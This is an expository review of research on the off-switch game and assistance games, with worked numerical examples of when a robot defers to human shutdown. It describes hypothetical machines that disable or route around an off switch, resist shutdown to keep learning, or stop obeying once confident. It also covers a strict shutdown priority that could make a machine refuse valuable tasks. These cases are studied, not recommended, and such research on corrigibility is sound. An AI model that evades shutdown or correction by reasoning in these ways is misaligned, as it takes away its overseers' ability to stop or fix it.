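Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) also used this framework to study shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game*. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human, but it doesn't know *U*. The robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

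A rational human allows the action if *U* is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so

value of waiting = E[max(*U*, 0)]

Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

Suppose *U* is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Waiting is worth 0.6, because the human stops the action when *U* is −1. The difference of 0.4 is the EVOI of the human's answer. As with the flights, it equals the expected loss from acting without that answer.

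The robot gains from waiting only because the human's choice depends on *U*. If lightning had a 40 per cent chance of switching the robot off, whatever it was planning, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, less than the 0.2 from acting at once. The robot would also do better to act at once if a person pressed the switch at random.

### People who press the switch by mistake

Now suppose the human gives the wrong verdict at rate *e*. Good actions go ahead with probability 0.6 × (1 − *e*) and bad ones with probability 0.4 × *e*, so waiting is worth

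0.6 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × *e* = 0.6 − *e*

The robot waits only if *e* is below 0.4. If it is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth 0.95 − *e*, so it waits only if *e* is below 0.05. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot defers only if the person's error rate is lower than its own estimated error rate.

Unequal stakes change the limit. Suppose a bad action has a utility of −10 instead of −1. For a robot that is 95 per cent sure an action is good, the expected utility is 0.45 for acting and 0.95 − 1.45*e* for waiting, so it waits for anyone who errs less than about 34 per cent of the time.

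Free information never lowers expected utility, because an assistant that only hears an answer can ignore it. An off switch is binding, so waiting can be worse than acting. With equal stakes and a human who errs 10 per cent of the time, the robot that is 95 per cent sure still gives the action a 0.68 probability of being good after hearing "stop". It would therefore carry on whatever the human said, so the answer has no value as advice. If the robot must obey, expected utility falls from 0.9 to 0.85.

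Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off in a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They add that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

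Designers could make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain than its evidence justifies, but its users would be worse off. In the example above, they would get 0.85 on average instead of 0.9. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives a series of orders and learns from them. They prove that obeying every order is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise the robot disobeys more often as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human. The human benefits from this if the robot's model is right. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

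### A robot that mishears, or doesn't want to know

Even a perfectly rational human doesn't guarantee that a robot will defer if the robot may misunderstand the human's answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) starts from an example by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the papers on assistance games and the off switch. An assistant called Rob is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking has an expected utility of 10 and asking her first has an expected utility of 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the expected utilities are 40 for booking and 40.5 for asking.

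Because Rob gains so little by asking, a small chance of mishearing Alice is enough to reverse the choice. If a bad line swaps her "yes" and "no" 2 per cent of the time, asking and obeying what Rob hears is worth about 39.7, so Rob books without asking. Asking is better only if the error rate is below about 1.2 per cent. With the first range, asking is better up to an error rate of almost 31 per cent.

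Neth also argues that a machine might not value information at all. The proof that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update by Bayes' rule. Some other decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes or replace exact probabilities with ranges, and agents that follow them sometimes prefer not to learn. Exact Bayesian updating can also take an impractical amount of computation, so a sensible machine would allow for some chance of updating incorrectly. Designers could avoid these other decision theories, but Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and might want machines that are too.

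This second argument is weaker in the simplest off-switch game than in general. If the human is rational and there is no misunderstanding, waiting turns out at least as well as acting, whatever *U* is. Any sensible decision rule would therefore permit waiting, including one that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The robot doesn't have to update correctly either, because the human makes the decision. Aversion to information matters when the human's answer could mislead, and a cautious machine may then weigh the risk of a mistaken "yes" or "no" more heavily than an expected-utility maximiser would.

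### Robots with the wrong model

So far the robot's beliefs about people have been reasonable. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers what happens when programmers make a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In the main example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have entered a wrong sign, which makes the robot score the −50 case as +54.

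A robot with this error prefers the risky action in both cases, so nothing the human says can change its choice. A shutdown order only reveals which case it is in. The reward is −50 in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5. No other case gives more than 2, so the human can expect to lose overall, with or without an off switch.

Programming the robot to obey every shutdown order works better. The human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an expected reward of 0.9. But a faulty robot will take a route on which the switch doesn't work if it can find one. Carey tries two repairs. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot shut itself down. Compensating the robot for exactly what it loses makes it indifferent to being shut down, so it avoids the switch whenever doing so brings the slightest benefit.

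Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same trouble. Suppose a robot thinks 95 per cent of its proposals are good when only 60 per cent are, and the human judging them errs 10 per cent of the time. The robot acts without waiting for the human's decision and achieves an average utility of 0.2, although waiting would have achieved 0.5.

Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out some of the features that mattered to the human. These robots obeyed too rarely, and some did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to but still did better than a fully obedient one. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

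They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have chosen each ordered action itself if that order had been its only evidence about the human. A robot with a suitable model would nearly always have chosen the same action, so if the robot often would have chosen differently, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others.

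Carey describes a robot that passes a similar test and is still dangerous. It confuses a good action with a bad one, records both under the same name, and always performs the bad one. Its predictions of the human's orders look perfect, so it stops obeying and keeps performing the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, people can no longer stop it. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the program is wrong.

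### When there is nothing left to learn

A broader objection comes from AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *Problem of fully updated deference*, a machine that defers because it is uncertain can do even better by finding out what it needs to know and then no longer deferring.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a machine that considers three theories equally likely: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and people rush to switch it off, so it rules those out. It could guess between the other two, with a 50 per cent chance of being right, or make half of each and get half the possible value. Letting people switch it off is better than either if they would achieve more than half of that value by themselves. But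 the machine could also resist being switched off, find out which of the two theories is true, and get the full value.

In the earlier example, waiting for a human who errs at rate *e* is worth 0.6 − *e*. If the robot could instead disable the switch and study the human until its own error rate was *f*, that would be worth 0.6 − *f*, so the robot would prefer it whenever *f* is smaller than *e*. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot can learn about *U* only from the off switch. They acknowledge that with another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

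Once the machine has learned all it can, it maximises the average utility under its final belief, as the robot did when it made staples as if θ were 1/6. Any remaining uncertainty doesn't affect its behaviour, so it acts like a machine with a fixed goal. If its prior left out what people really want, that goal may be bad, and further protests won't change it. A machine that could foresee this would have a reason to avoid shutdown from the start.

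Trying to prevent this by making the machine believe that it can't learn people's utility from watching them would also remove its reason to defer. The machine has reason to defer only if people's choices are a good guide to their utility, and in that case it can learn from those choices.

### Broad priors and correct posteriors

Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, gives several replies in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. He argues that a machine would become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior ruled out all the better ones. With a broad prior, it would approach the truth gradually and be cautious in the meantime. He also argues that the prior doesn't have to include people's exact utility function. If the machine ends up with one that gives people 99.9 per cent of the utility they could have had, they are probably still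 far better off than on their own.

That second reply depends on how we measure the error. If the machine's estimate is within ε of the true utility for every available option, the loss is at most 2ε. But an estimate can be accurate for nearly all options and very wrong about a few, and a machine that searches for the highest score may pick one of those few.

Russell also argues that "do nothing and keep observing" is an action, so unless it is certain to be harmless, the machine should propose it and let people refuse. This follows from the off-switch theorem if people are rational, but the theorem no longer applies if they make more mistakes than the machine expects to make.

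Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops investigating when it expects no further evidence worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people can currently state would lead the machine to values far from human ones. If somebody found a rule that worked, people still could not stop the resulting machine, although they would not need to.

Russell's side is clearly right that people are better off when a machine follows its posterior, provided the posterior is correct. A robot that is right 95 per cent of the time serves people better by acting than by deferring to someone who errs 10 per cent of the time. People need the off switch for cases in which the posterior is wrong.

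Suppose the designers think there is a 10 per cent chance that something has gone wrong with this robot's model, in which case all its proposals are bad. They would then value acting at 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.71 and waiting at 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.755. They want the robot to wait, but it prefers to act because it doesn't share their doubt. If its prior included that doubt, it would give the action a 0.855 probability of being good, and would wait for anyone who errs less than 14.5 per cent of the time.

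A broad prior can therefore produce the deference designers want, as long as they can describe what might go wrong and the machine can't dismiss those faults too easily. It doesn't help with faults nobody anticipated, or with faults in the code that updates the machine's beliefs. Carey's separate shutdown module is the better safeguard for those, although nobody in this debate has shown how to stop a capable machine from working around it.

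### Forced choices and an absolute priority

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, revisit the off-switch game with a robot that first learns from a set of the human's choices. They prove again that a rational human always keeps control. If the human makes random errors, the robot stays under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about the human's utility. In the one-action example, a robot that replaced its belief with a single best guess would value acting at 1 and waiting at 1 − *e*, so it would never wait. The proof assumes that the human has a single utility function and that the robot knows the right prior and how large the errors tend to be.

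Benavoli and colleagues then drop the assumption of a single utility function. Someone with incomplete preferences may choose differently each time they face two options they don't rank, and a robot that assumes complete preferences will mistake this for irrationality. Suppose a person never makes a mistake but has no ranking for 30 per cent of the pairs of options, and picks at random between those. When the robot repeats its questions, 15 per cent of the answers change. If it assumes a fixed error rate, it will estimate that rate at about 8 per cent. A robot that is 95 per cent sure of its plan would then stop deferring to this person. Most of the preference data used to train language models could cause this problem, because it is collected without giving people the option to say that they can't choose.

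Their third result, on shutdown, builds on work by Elliott Thornley, who showed that a machine capable enough to be useful will often prefer that its shutdown button be pressed, or that it not be, and will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. Benavoli and colleagues propose making obedience to a shutdown order infinitely more important than any other task. The machine compares its options by obedience first and considers their other merits only to break ties.

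This meets the requirements for shutdown, but the deference now comes from the designers rather than from uncertainty about what people want. The designers would also have to get the machine to adopt the priority, which Benavoli and colleagues say is hard to learn from preference data. Because the priority is infinite, a machine that applied it strictly would refuse any task that lowered the chance of hearing a shutdown order by even one in a billion, however valuable the task was.

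### Understanding the human in one move

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call a robot "corrigible" if the human can steer it to any goal, whatever the robot believed at first. Their result is therefore about correcting the robot's goal and doesn't cover switching it off.

In one example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. Shape 1 needs both new blocks at the side, while shape 2 needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants shape 1 and puts a block at the side.

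A robot that takes this move literally learns little, because a human who wanted shape 2 might have done the same. If its prior for shape 1 is *b*, its posterior is at most 2*b* / (1 + *b*), however rational it thinks the human is. If *b* is 0.2, the posterior is at most 1/3. The robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape, and no move by the human could have prevented this.

A robot reasons differently if it expects the human to be signaling. Someone who wanted shape 2 would have put their block on top, because the robot would then have been sure to add the other block at the side. The robot therefore infers from a block at the side that the human wants shape 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy in a class of assistance games, and that a computer can find that strategy about as quickly as if the goal were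 known.

The class is narrow because each possible goal must have its own action that signals it, and signalling must not make the human worse off. The robot's list of goals must also be complete, and the proof covers the limit in which both players are fully rational.

The robot also depends on people to signal which shape they want. Suppose 80 per cent of people want shape 2, and those people place their block at the side or on top at random. The signal-reading robot then builds the wrong shape 40 per cent of the time, while the literal robot is wrong only for the 20 per cent who want shape 1. People might learn to signal after a few failures, but the study only calculated examples and did not test human partners.

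*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who learn to understand each other over many rounds. The human's preference can change from round to round, and the assistant sees only what the human does and the reward that follows. The paper gives fast learning methods for both players and proves that their average reward eventually reaches at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed joint strategy would have earned. Guaranteeing a higher percentage would take an impractical amount of computation, unless a standard assumption in computer science is false.

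The players approach that 63 per cent faster if they agree on a code beforehand. Ignoring slowly growing factors, halving their average shortfall then takes four times as many rounds, compared with 16 times as many without a code.

The guarantee holds only if the human also follows a learning method and the assistant sees the true reward after each round. Few real assistants can see the true reward, since a satisfied user may still have lost utility. The sequence of preferences must also be fixed before the first round, so the result doesn't apply to an assistant that changes what its user wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits when preferences can respond to earlier rounds.
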